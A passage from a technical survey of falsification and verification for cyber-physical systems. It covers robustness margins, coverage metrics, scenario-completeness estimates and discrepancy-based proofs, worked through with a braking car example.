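The braking car never speeds up, so it approaches the obstacle at no more than 25 m/s. With samples every 0.01 s, every moment is within 0.005 s of a sample, and the gap can shrink by at most 0.125 m in that time. Any margin above 0.125 m therefore guarantees that the car also meets the requirement between samples. The car's margin of 3.42 m would be enough even with samples 0.25 s apart. In the near miss on AT1, also sampled every 0.01 s, the transmission model's speed peaked at 119.6 against a limit of 120. The speed would have to change by more than 80 per second to exceed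 the limit between samples.

Formulas with several time conditions need the stricter test in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007). The margin must exceed the largest possible change over a full step between samples, which is 0.25 m for the braking car. The tester must also compute the margin for a stricter formula, in which each "always" interval is one step longer at both ends and each "eventually" interval is one step shorter. Every interval must contain a sample, because otherwise "always A, from second 1 to second 2" would pass when there was nothing to check.

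In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal changes by at most 3 per unit of time and is sampled every 0.2 units, so the margin must exceed 0.6 to guarantee that the requirement holds between samples. The margin is 0.74, so the continuous signal meets the requirement. With a margin of 0.5, the samples would not have been enough to show this, and the tester would have needed a shorter step. A shorter step doesn't help with a signal that jumps, such as the selected gear, which can change by a whole gear within any step. Fainekos and Pappas also assume that the simulation is accurate, so their result doesn't cover numerical errors in the samples.

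### What a large margin leaves open

A margin is a distance, so it doesn't determine how likely the system is to fail. At 25 m/s and 70 m, the braking car has a margin of 3.42 m when its brakes work exactly as designed. If its deceleration and delay vary with standard deviations of 0.1 m/s² and 0.02 s, about one approach in 2,000 fails. Doubling both standard deviations raises this to about one in 20, although the margin of the original run is still 3.42 m.

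A margin also gives no information about neighbouring inputs. At the edge of the faulty car's patch, changing the speed by 0.02 m/s changes the margin from 6.2 m to −18.4 m. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the final gaps in the two runs differ by about 24.5 m, which is more than the size of either margin.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate a failure probability from margins even if no run has failed. It relies on a mathematical result about rare values: for most common distributions, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The tester makes many independent random runs, keeps the near misses with margins below a threshold u, and fits this distribution to them:

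P(margin < u − y, given margin < u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly near misses become rarer as the margin falls. The shape ξ determines how the tail ends. If ξ is negative, there is a lowest possible margin. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Setting y = u gives the probability that a near miss is a failure.

Small errors in ξ can change the estimated failure probability greatly. Suppose 10,000 runs produce no failures and 100 margins below 2 m, and the fit gives σ = 0.25 m and ξ = 0. The estimated failure probability is 0.01 × e^(−8), or about 3.4 in a million. With 100 margins in the fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If σ stays the same, the estimate is one in a billion for ξ = −0.1 and 28 in a million for ξ = 0.1. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 300 in a million for these runs, which is much weaker but requires no assumption about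 the shape of the tail.

The method also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. In 5,000 uniform random runs of the correct braking car, about 30 have margins below 8.4 m. These margins become rarer towards 3.42 m in a pattern that corresponds to ξ = −0.5. A good fit would put the lowest possible margin at about 3.42 m and the failure probability at zero, which is right for this car. But 5,000 runs of the faulty car have a 61% chance of missing its faulty patch, and the tester would then reach the same conclusion about that car.

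A short campaign gives an imprecise estimate of the failure probability because it contains few near misses, and halving the standard error of ξ takes about four times as many near misses. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines the margin. The runs that come closest to a collision in metres may not be the ones that come closest in seconds, so the two measures can give different estimates for the same campaign.

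### Engine speed against vehicle speed

The rules for "and" and "or" compare numbers without regard to their units. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. In their example, a car's speed must be above 20 km/h whenever its engine speed is above 4,000 rpm. At each moment, the margin is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 50 km/h, the two values are 1,000 and 30, so the margin is 1,000. If the car slows to 10 km/h, the margin is still 1,000, although the car is much closer to a violation. The margin gives a search no information about vehicle speed until the engine is very close to 4,000 rpm.

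When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its margin is the smaller of their two margins, so vehicle speed usually masks engine speed. Suppose vehicle speed must stay below 120 km/h and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. At 100 km/h and 4,500 rpm, the margins are 20 and 280, so the combined margin is 20. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) predicts that a conventional search on this requirement will look only for violations of the vehicle speed limit.

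Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a similar requirement by multiplying the model's speed output and the speed limit by the same factor. The table shows how many of 30 attempts found a violation.

| Speed multiplied by | Standard search | Search that treats the two conditions separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

The car, the requirement and the inputs that violate it were the same in every row. Rescaling changed only the numbers that guided the search. The search in the right-hand column avoids comparing the two margins by trying to violate one condition at a time, favouring the condition on which it is making more progress relative to that condition's own scale.

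Rescaling changes which nearby traces the theorem covers, though it never changes the sign of a margin. If the distance between two traces is the largest difference in any signal, the margin of 20 in the "and" example covers differences of up to 20 km/h and 20 rpm, and 20 rpm is trivial for an engine. If the team measures engine speed in thousands of rpm, the margin becomes 0.28, which covers 280 rpm but only 0.28 km/h. The team therefore has to decide which differences in speed and rpm should count as equally large.

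In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2023) rescale the margin to between 0 and 1 so that their neural networks can represent it better. They assign 0 to every violation, so the rescaled margin can't show which of two violations is worse.

### Passing because the condition never applied

A requirement of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. A trace that passes for this reason satisfies the requirement vacuously.

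Under the ARCH-COMP requirement AT6a, for example, if the transmission model's engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, its vehicle speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. In symbols, this is (□[0,30] ω < 3000) → (□[0,4] v < 35), where ω is engine speed and v is vehicle speed. If the engine reaches 3,000 rpm at any moment in those 30 s, the requirement holds regardless of vehicle speed. A run in which the car is too fast at second 3 therefore still satisfies the requirement if the engine first reaches 3,000 rpm at second 29.

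Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 50 within 4 s. The speed condition has a margin of −15, but the engine condition fails by 1,500 rpm, so AT6a has a margin of +1,500. A campaign of full-throttle runs could produce thousands of such passes without testing the speed limit. For this requirement, Khandait and colleagues list a hand-written hint for the tool ATheNA that steers the average throttle towards 45%. This moderate setting presumably lets the car gain speed without pushing the engine past 3,000 rpm.

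Some formulas hold for every possible trace. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 s, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 s. A participant wrote

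◇[0,30] ((v > 100) → □[0,20] (v > 100)),

where the diamond stands for "eventually". If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 s, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it is above 100 for the first 20 s, and the formula holds again. A car that never moves satisfies it with a margin of 100. Replacing the arrow with "and" corrects the mistake.

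Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that detects such formulas before any simulation, along with formulas that no trace can satisfy and formulas with redundant parts. The tool can't detect every vacuous pass in advance. AT6a, for example, is a sensible formula that only some traces satisfy vacuously, so the researchers also check the traces from the campaign. For AT6a, a tester should report how many runs kept the engine below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 s, since only those runs tested the speed limit.

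### Other ways to score a trace

The standard margin of an "always" requirement depends on a single moment, so very different runs can have the same margin. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car with adaptive cruise control behind another car, using 400 combinations of acceleration and braking by the car in front. In one region of the input space, every run had the same margin, because the car in front pulled away and the distance between the cars was closest to its limit at the start. A search in that region cannot use the margin to choose which input to try next.

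They compared the standard margin with a score that averages the margin over time if the requirement holds and equals the standard margin if it fails. The two always have the same sign, so the verdict doesn't change, but the runs in that region now have different scores.

However, a trace that deviates by less than the average margin can still violate the requirement. For the braking car at 25 m/s and 70 m, the average margin over 10 s is 13.6 m, but a trace that ends only 4 m closer to the obstacle violates it.

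Averaging can also lead to more severe counterexamples. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) searched for violations of a requirement that engine speed stay at or below 4,000 rpm and vehicle speed at or below 100 for 30 s. In the run that minimised the standard margin, both signals exceeded their limits, but the margin reflected only the worst moment of engine speed. The average-based score counted every violating part of both signals and led to a more severe violation. It took 0.41 ms per trace to compute, versus 0.34 ms for the standard margin.

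Other scores take timing into account. Suppose a car must reach a speed of 80 within 10 s. One car gets there after 2 s and another after 9.9 s, and both peak at 90. Both have a standard margin of 10, although the second almost missed the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of operators such as "eventually", which give a higher score to a car that reaches the required speed earlier.

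None of these scores is best for every search. Ramezani (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that a score could do better than the others on some problems and worse on others, and suggested using several in one search. A team can choose whichever score finds violations fastest, then compute the standard margin from the saved traces when it needs a distance.

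## What does coverage measure, and when does it support a verdict?

While a margin describes a single run, coverage describes how much of the range of possibilities a campaign's runs exercised together. Testers usually report it as a percentage, which depends on what they count, such as regions of the input space, combinations of conditions, types of traffic scenario or parts of the software. The same campaign can therefore reach 100% on one count and stay near zero on another.

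### Gaps between test points

One measure of coverage for a continuous input space is dispersion, the largest distance from any input to the nearest tested one. If 1 m/s and 1 m count as equal, the 496 runs of the braking car at whole-number speeds and distances have a dispersion of 0.71, because the inputs farthest from any run are at the centres of the grid squares. The late-braking fault occupies a patch of 0.15 m/s by 0.3 m, which fits easily between tested inputs. A grid with a dispersion below 0.075 is certain to hit the patch, because a circle of that radius fits inside it, but such a grid needs about 40,000 runs.

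Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative. They describe an alternative that averages over a reference grid of n points with spacing δ:

coverage = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ

Here dⱼ is the distance from the j-th grid point to the nearest run. The faulty car passes all 496 runs. Their coverage is 100% on a reference grid with a spacing of 1, because there is a run at every grid point, but only 26% on a grid with a spacing of 0.5.

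Star discrepancy measures how evenly the runs are spread. For each box-shaped region, it compares the region's share of the runs with its share of the volume, and takes the largest difference. If an optimiser makes 90% of its runs in a corner with 1% of the volume, the discrepancy is at least 0.89, so coverage, defined as one minus the discrepancy, is at most 11%.

Testers can also measure coverage of the states the system reached instead of the inputs they chose. The system may be unable to reach most states, so coverage can stay low however long the campaign runs. For this case, Corso and colleagues describe a growth metric, the increase in coverage per additional run, and testing can stop when it falls below a threshold. Low growth may mean that no reachable states are left to cover, but it may also mean that the search is stuck.

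### Ten factors with five values each

Testers often replace continuous ranges with a few values. Suppose a scenario has ten factors, such as the weather, the road surface and the speed of the car in front, and each has five possible values. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations. Running them all at 47 seconds each, as in the truck simulations described earlier, would take one machine 14.5 years.

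Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors at a time. In a small example from NIST, the American standards institute, four on/off settings have 16 configurations, but five tests can cover all four combinations of any two settings. Such a table of tests is called a covering array. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) reports that 45 tests can cover every pair of values for 20 factors with five values each. Dropping ten of the factors leaves 45 tests for the other ten, and this suite takes about 35 minutes to run.

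Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 two-way combinations. The suite covers all of them. The ten factors also form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, which makes 15,000 three-way combinations. A single test contains 120 of these, one for each group, so 45 tests contain at most 5,400, or 36%.

Suppose the car fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and a pedestrian steps out from the left. The suite includes each pair of these conditions, but it may well have no test with all three. A three-way combination picked at random has at least a 64% chance of being missing from the suite, and a four-way combination has at least a 93% chance.

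How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real failure. Bryce and colleagues collect results from several kinds of software, showing what percentage of failures tests could trigger by combining up to a given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
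| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs would have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures. Covering all six-way combinations would have caught every one, but that takes at least 15,625 tests when each factor has five values. None of these programs drives a vehicle, and Bryce and colleagues themselves call the results "not conclusive".

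The choice of values can matter more than the number of combinations. The braking car example has only two factors, so 25 tests cover every combination of five speeds and five distances. They still miss the late-braking fault unless one of the 25 points falls inside the small region where the fault occurs.

### Scenario types and the operational design domain

Driving tests usually start from a list of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes scenario coverage, which concerns how traffic develops over time, from situation coverage, which concerns its arrangement at one moment. Requirements coverage measures which acceptance criteria the tests have checked.

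*WM-Cov* (2026) combines several such lists into one score. For each dimension, such as road conditions or the behaviour of other vehicles, it computes the share of categories that occur in at least one run. It does the same for selected pairs of dimensions and takes a weighted average. If a campaign covers 90% of the single categories and 40% of the pairs, equal weights give 65%. Putting 90% of the weight on single categories gives 85% for the same runs. One dimension is the type of failure, so a car that never fails leaves some categories empty and can score lower than a car that does fail.

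A further problem is that testers take many scenarios from recorded traffic, which may not cover the whole operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether the scenarios cover the domain from whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. For example, if the domain includes snow but the recordings don't, the scenarios could cover everything relevant in the recordings and still miss part of the domain. The paper's experiment extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions, but the paper leaves it to future research to measure whether the recordings and the scenarios are complete.

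Industry has no agreed threshold either. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners at several companies described adding scenarios from road data and generators but reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

### Coverage inside the software

Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Line coverage counts lines, and stricter criteria count the outcomes of the conditions in each decision. Coverage can reveal faults that leave no sign in the traces. If the late-braking fault is in a branch that runs only for the speeds and distances in the patch, the 496 runs never execute that branch, and a line-coverage report will list it as untested.

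But running a line does not test it for every value. If the same fault came from a slightly wrong number in a formula that runs every time, line coverage would be 100% and the coverage report would not reveal the fault. Kapinski and colleagues add that tools that generate tests to meet a coverage target may fail to reach it on large models.

A neural network largely executes the same code for every input, so line coverage is of little use and researchers measure its neurons instead. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, which counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If 800 of 1,000 neurons have exceeded it, coverage is 80%. A newer criterion, NLC, measures how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together across the tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more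 than a dozen criteria published since 2017, most of which count individual neurons.

### Estimating how many types are missing

Covering a fixed list of scenarios takes longer by drawing at random than by working through it in order, because repeats become more common as more of the scenarios have been tested. Nazaria (2018), in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the order of growth as n log n for a list of n scenarios. A list of 1,000 equally likely scenarios takes about 7,500 random draws on average. Nazaria adds that even testing the whole list guarantees correct behaviour only if it contains all the relevant scenarios.

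In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) try to check that assumption with recorded traffic. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to get every player.

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and count how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability such as one in 1,000, and scale the other probabilities down to make room for it.
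3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws, S, within which 95% of the simulations finish.
4. If the recordings contain more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up, stop collecting.

With an imaginary type at a probability of one in 1,000, S is 2,991 for 15 known types and 3,001 for 45. The zero-failure formula gives 2,995 for the same probability, since a type that has not appeared is mathematically the same as a failure that has not occurred. For an invented city distribution with 30 types, S rises to 46,007 because some of those types have probabilities of only one in 10,000, and the simulation must run until they appear too, although the engineers have already seen them.

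Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to highD in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, using a neural network to sort 9,841 scenarios into categories. For an imaginary type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, S was 3,853 with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. The 9,841 scenarios would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but as far too few with 128.

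Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, contrary to Hauer and colleagues. The rarity of the rarest category seems a better explanation. If a category contains only one of the 9,841 scenarios, it takes about 29,500 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. When the imaginary type is even rarer, at one in 100,000, all the lists need about 300,000 draws.

The method depends heavily on how the data were collected. It assumes independent draws with constant probabilities, and Hauer and colleagues warn against recording only one straight 10 km stretch of motorway. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data to contain roughly equal numbers of lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and cars keeping their lane, so the frequencies in their data don't match real traffic.

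Somebody also has to recognise when a scenario belongs to a new type. The neural network can't do this, because it assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category. Hauer and colleagues mention a kangaroo as an object that can challenge a driving system, but a kangaroo could not appear in Roßberg and colleagues' scenarios, which contain only the positions and speeds of vehicles.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies their methods to machine learning, with operating conditions in place of species. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 recorded scenarios include six types that appear once and three that appear twice, the estimate is 6/10,000, or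 0.06%. Chao's estimator gives a lower bound of 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 unseen types.

Like the coupon-collector method, these estimates need representative data and a reliable way to recognise types. But they use the rare types in the data instead of assuming a single missing one, so they indicate when many rare types remain.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that when there are many types of hazard and each is rare, it may cost too much to find enough unknown hazards. For example, if 100,000 hazardous types each have a probability of one in 10 million, together they make up 1% of traffic. A million recorded scenarios would reveal about 9,500 of them. Even if engineers fixed the car's behaviour in all of these, the remaining types would still make up 0.9% of traffic.

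### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Evidence from autonomous driving that higher coverage finds more faults is limited. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared two ways of generating road maps, one of which aimed for situations that earlier maps had not covered. This method covered more situations in the same computing time but was less effective at finding faults than expected. In further experiments with between 200 and 2,500 candidate maps, situation coverage ranged from 38% to 68% and correlated only weakly with the share of runs that found a fault, possibly because the faults were easy to find. Even at the lowest coverage, about 71% of runs found at least one.

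Later work has a similar weakness. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) set out to correlate coverage-like measures with failures, using 28,964 scenarios for the Apollo driving system and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. In both collections, 45% of the scenarios fail, so five scenarios picked at random have a 95% chance of including a failure. Such a collection can't show whether coverage helps find a fault that affects one input in 10,000. The study also built its test suites by choosing what share of failing scenarios to include. A correlation in these suites would show that failing scenarios are more varied than passing ones, but a tester who raises coverage doesn't know in advance which scenarios fail.

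Tests chosen for a specific reason have produced clearer results. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested situations where a car must switch from driving cautiously to moving ahead past an obstacle. They identified the most critical positions and speeds and found major defects in four driving systems, including accidents and traffic-rule violations. They say random simulation would have difficulty finding these defects because the defects depend on finely tuned positions and speeds.

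Ren and colleagues tested seven neural network coverage criteria on five language models. They compared inputs designed to make a model fail with inputs that contained only random noise. If coverage indicates errors, the inputs designed to cause failure should raise it much more than the noise does. The difference was 0.32%, which suggests that coverage rose mostly because the inputs were new.

The criteria did better at measuring variety. They tracked the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, and the balance between categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide input generation produced slightly more inputs that made the models fail (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). The study tested language models rather than driving controllers, so its results may not apply to controllers, but they give little reason to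 treat neuron coverage as a sign that a controller is safe.

### What coverage adds to a verdict

Coverage supports a proof only together with a limit on how fast the margin can change from one input to the next. Li and colleagues rely on a different outside assumption, that passing the most critical tests implies passing the less critical ones. This is true of the correct braking car, so a single run at the highest speed and the shortest distance is enough to verify it. It is not true of the faulty car, which passes the same run but fails in less critical tests.

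When test runs are sampled at random, a campaign without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure probability, whatever its coverage. After 299 runs drawn at random from ordinary driving without a failure, the failure probability is below 1% at 95% confidence, even if the runs miss most of the scenarios on a list.

Coverage can still show where that bound is uninformative. If wet nights make up 1% of driving, about three of the 299 runs take place on one. If all three pass, they show only that the car fails in less than 63% of wet-night encounters. Another 299 runs drawn at random from wet-night driving, with no failures, would lower this figure to 1%. These runs have to be random, because a hand-picked wet-night scenario would count toward coverage without supporting any bound on the failure probability.

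Without random sampling or outside knowledge about the system, coverage supports neither a proof nor a probability. The faulty car passed a campaign with 100% coverage of the whole-number grid, and the correct verdict on that campaign is "unfalsified".

### Looking for behaviour that nobody listed

A low coverage figure can be useful even if a high one proves little, as long as the gap is on a list. If a branch was never executed or a scenario database has no wet nights, engineers can see what to test next without knowing whether there is a fault. But coverage measured against a list cannot reveal that a condition is missing if nobody thought to include it.

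In *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, Wehbe and Bak try to find such cases without a list of scenarios or a specification. They try to make the system go through as many different sequences of modes as possible, such as the gears of a transmission. They assume that if several inputs give the same sequence, every input between them does too, so they skip the region those inputs enclose. The better variant of their method picks the next input as far as possible from all such regions.

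In one benchmark, where an object moves across a grid of cells, this variant found an average of more than 136 sequences in 5,000 simulations. Random sampling found fewer than half as many in 100,000. The advantage was smaller on an automatic transmission, where Wehbe and Bak used 13 pass/fail results instead of a mode sequence. Their method needed an average of 232 simulations to find 17 different patterns, while random sampling needed 531. They only hypothesise that rare sequences often indicate problems, so an engineer still has to review what the method finds.

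This method would fail on the faulty braking car. At all four corners of the input space, the car drives, brakes and stops. Those four inputs enclose the whole rectangle, so after running them the method would skip every other input, including those where the car brakes late and crashes. Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that real systems are unlikely to satisfy their assumption strictly, and suggest occasionally sampling inside the regions that the method would otherwise skip. For this car, only those samples could find the crashes, and the method would be no better than uniform random sampling.

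## When do finitely many simulations amount to a proof?

A grid of passing runs amounts to a proof if the tester also knows how fast the margin can change between grid points. The braking car is simple enough to show the whole argument.

### A proof from 256 runs

The car's margin is d − 0.5v − v²/12 − 2. As the speed rises, the margin falls by 0.5 + v/6 metres for each extra m/s. This rate is highest at 25 m/s, where it reaches 4.67 m. Each extra metre of distance adds exactly 1 m. If two inputs differ by Δv in speed and Δd in distance, their margins therefore differ by at most

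4.67 |Δv| + |Δd|.

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz bound.

The tester simulates every whole-number speed from 10 to 25 m/s at every second metre of distance from 70 to 100 m, for a total of 16 × 16 = 256 runs. Every input in the rectangle is within 0.5 m/s and 1 m of a grid point, so its margin differs from that point's by at most 0.5 × 4.67 + 1 = 3.33 m. The lowest margin on the grid is 3.42 m, at 25 m/s and 70 m. Every input therefore has a margin of at least 0.08 m, and the verdict for this model is "proved".

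A slightly coarser grid, with distance steps of 3 m, would not be enough, because margins could then differ by 3.83 m, which is more than 3.42 m. The tester could not conclude anything from that grid, even though the car is the same and every run still passes.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of sixteen values for each of six parameters requires 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, runs, which would take one machine more than five years at 10 s a run. Even this grid may be too coarse, because each extra parameter adds to how much the margin can change between grid points.

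### The faulty car passes the same test

No grid point falls between 24.50 and 24.65 m/s, so the car with the late-braking fault also passes all 256 runs. By the same argument, a tester would wrongly conclude that this car never comes within 2 m of the obstacle, but it crashes at 24.6 m/s and 71.2 m.

The arithmetic is correct, but the bound of 4.67 is false for this car. It came from equations that assume the car always brakes after 0.5 s, which the faulty car does not. The car's margin jumps at the edge of the faulty patch, so no finite bound holds, and a finer grid would not repair the argument.

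The tester can't get a reliable bound from the runs either. On this grid, the steepest change between neighbouring speeds is 4.58 m per m/s for both cars, between 24 and 25 m/s. That is too low a bound even for the correct car. The average slope between two points never exceeds the steepest slope between them, so such an estimate can be too low but never too high. Multiplying it by a safety factor helps, but the tester can't tell from the runs how large the factor must be.

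Random sampling supports a weaker claim. Suppose the tester draws 3,000 random pairs of inputs and the bound of 4.67 holds for every pair. By the zero-failure formula, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all pairs break the bound. That claim is true of the faulty car, for which about 0.02% of pairs break the bound because one input lies in the patch and the other doesn't. A sample of 3,000 random pairs has a 55% chance of including none of these exceptions. But the grid argument needs a bound with no exceptions, so an estimated bound makes its result statistical. Part-X's classification of regions has the same weakness, since it uses the runs to estimate how quickly the margin varies.

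### When the list of inputs is finite

A tester needs no bound if the input space is finite and the simulator is deterministic, because simulating every input settles the question. Nazaria describes a method that does this for systems exposed to disturbances such as a failing sensor. It generates every scenario in advance, divides the scenarios among many computers, and saves intermediate states so that a beginning shared by several scenarios is simulated only once. In one experiment this took about 27 hours on 64 eight-core machines, compared with more than 200 days for running the scenarios one after another.

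However, if the list includes sensor failures only at whole seconds, the campaign does not show what happens when the sensor fails at 2.5 s.

### Widening a trace into a tube

Most input spaces are continuous, so one run has to cover many inputs. If a run has a margin of 3.42 m, the margin theorem covers every trace that stays within 3.42 m of it. A proof still needs a reason why the traces from nearby inputs stay that close.

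Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, supply it with what they call a discrepancy function. This is an upper limit on how far apart two traces can be at time t, given where they started, and it must shrink to zero as the two starting points come together. For the braking car, the gaps in two runs differ after t seconds by at most

|Δd| + t |Δv|.

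The limit stops growing after 4.67 s, when even the fastest car has stopped, and the grid argument uses this value.

A tool can then verify the car as follows.

1. Treat the whole input space as one cell and simulate the input at its centre.
2. Widen the trace into a tube, using the discrepancy function and the size of the cell. The tube contains the trace of every input in the cell.
3. If the tube never touches the unsafe region, mark the cell as safe. If the whole tube is inside the unsafe region at some moment, return "unsafe".
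4. Otherwise split the cell and repeat the steps for each part.
5. Return "safe" when every cell is safe, or "unknown" if the time or memory runs out first.

The run from the centre of the rectangle, at 17.5 m/s and 85 m, ends 50.7 m from the obstacle. Other inputs differ from the centre by up to 7.5 m/s and 15 m, so the tube extends up to 50 m on either side of the trace. Its lower edge ends 0.7 m from the obstacle, less than the required 2 m, so the tool splits the rectangle at 17.5 m/s. The two new runs start at 13.75 and 21.25 m/s and end 62.4 m and 36.7 m from the obstacle. Their tubes extend only 32.5 m on either side, so their lower edges end 29.9 m and 4.2 m from the obstacle. Both distances exceed 2 m, so the proof takes three runs instead of the 256 that the fixed grid needed.

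### Good and bad discrepancy functions

Sensitivity analysis estimates the same tube by calculating how strongly the trace responds to a tiny change in the input, then scaling that response up to the size of the cell. Duggirala and colleagues point out that for nonlinear systems the estimate may be too large or too small, so it isn't a bound.

The braking car shows how this can go wrong. At 17.5 m/s, each extra m/s reduces the margin by 3.42 m. Applying that rate across the whole rectangle predicts a lowest margin of 8.1 m, but the true lowest margin is 3.42 m because the rate rises with speed. If the requirement were a gap of 7 m instead of 2 m, the predicted margin would still be positive, but the car would violate the requirement at 25 m/s and 70 m.

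A correct bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the rates of change in a system's equations have a Lipschitz bound L, the distance between two traces grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t. Duggirala and colleagues calculate L = 2.92 for a simple electrical circuit, so the bound after 5 s is about 2.2 million times the initial distance. The circuit actually settles down, and by then the distance has shrunk to less than 2% of its initial value. They obtain a much better discrepancy function for the same circuit from a contraction metric, a tool from control theory for showing that traces converge.

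Their software, C2E2, at first relied on users to provide the discrepancy function. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015), which analyses a model of a reflex in a worm's nervous system, says that finding one could be a barrier to verifying large models. A later version of C2E2 computes local discrepancy functions automatically. These are valid only over a small part of the state space, but *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) reports that the method keeps its guarantees when it uses them. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues used this version to verify a powertrain model that others had posed as a challenge to the field, and reported that to their knowledge they were the first to do so.

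The simulations also need error bounds, because a numerical solver only approximates the solution to the equations and records the state only at certain times. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) uses solvers that return small regions guaranteed to contain the true state. An ordinary simulator returns single points with no such guarantee, so a tube around its output could miss the true trace.

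Duggirala and colleagues prove that the algorithm's "safe" and "unsafe" answers are always correct. They also prove that it always finishes if the system is robustly safe, meaning that even a slightly widened set of traces would avoid the unsafe region, or robustly unsafe. If the system is only just safe, the algorithm may run forever. For example, the correct braking car's smallest gap is 5.4167 m. If the required gap were exactly that, a tube around the worst input could overlap the unsafe region no matter how many times the tool split the cell.

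*Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) notes that in systems that switch between modes, a widened tube can touch a switching condition that no real trace reaches. The tool then has to follow a mode change that never happens, and can return "unknown" for a safe system.

### Learning the discrepancy from a simulator

C2E2 needs equations, but a car manufacturer may have only a simulator made of code, diagrams and lookup tables. For such cases, *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) treats the logic that switches between modes, such as the decision to brake, as a known graph with permitted switching times. It treats the physics within each mode as a black box that it can only run.

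Their tool, DryVR, learns a discrepancy function for each mode from sample traces. It assumes that the distance between two traces grows or shrinks exponentially:

distance at time t ≤ K e^(γt) × initial distance.

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a straight line. For each pair of sample traces and each recorded time, the tool can plot the logarithm of (distance at time t ÷ initial distance) against t and look for a line that lies above all the points. The line's slope is γ, and its value at t = 0 is the logarithm of K. The tool uses the resulting function to widen simulations into tubes, much as C2E2 does.

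The step from the discrepancy function to the verdict is a proof, and Fan and colleagues' paper calls the algorithm sound "provided the learned discrepancy function is correct". Learning theory gives only a statistical guarantee of that correctness, namely that the function probably holds for nearly all traces. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, 15 to 20 traces typically gave a function that worked for nearly 100% of simulations.

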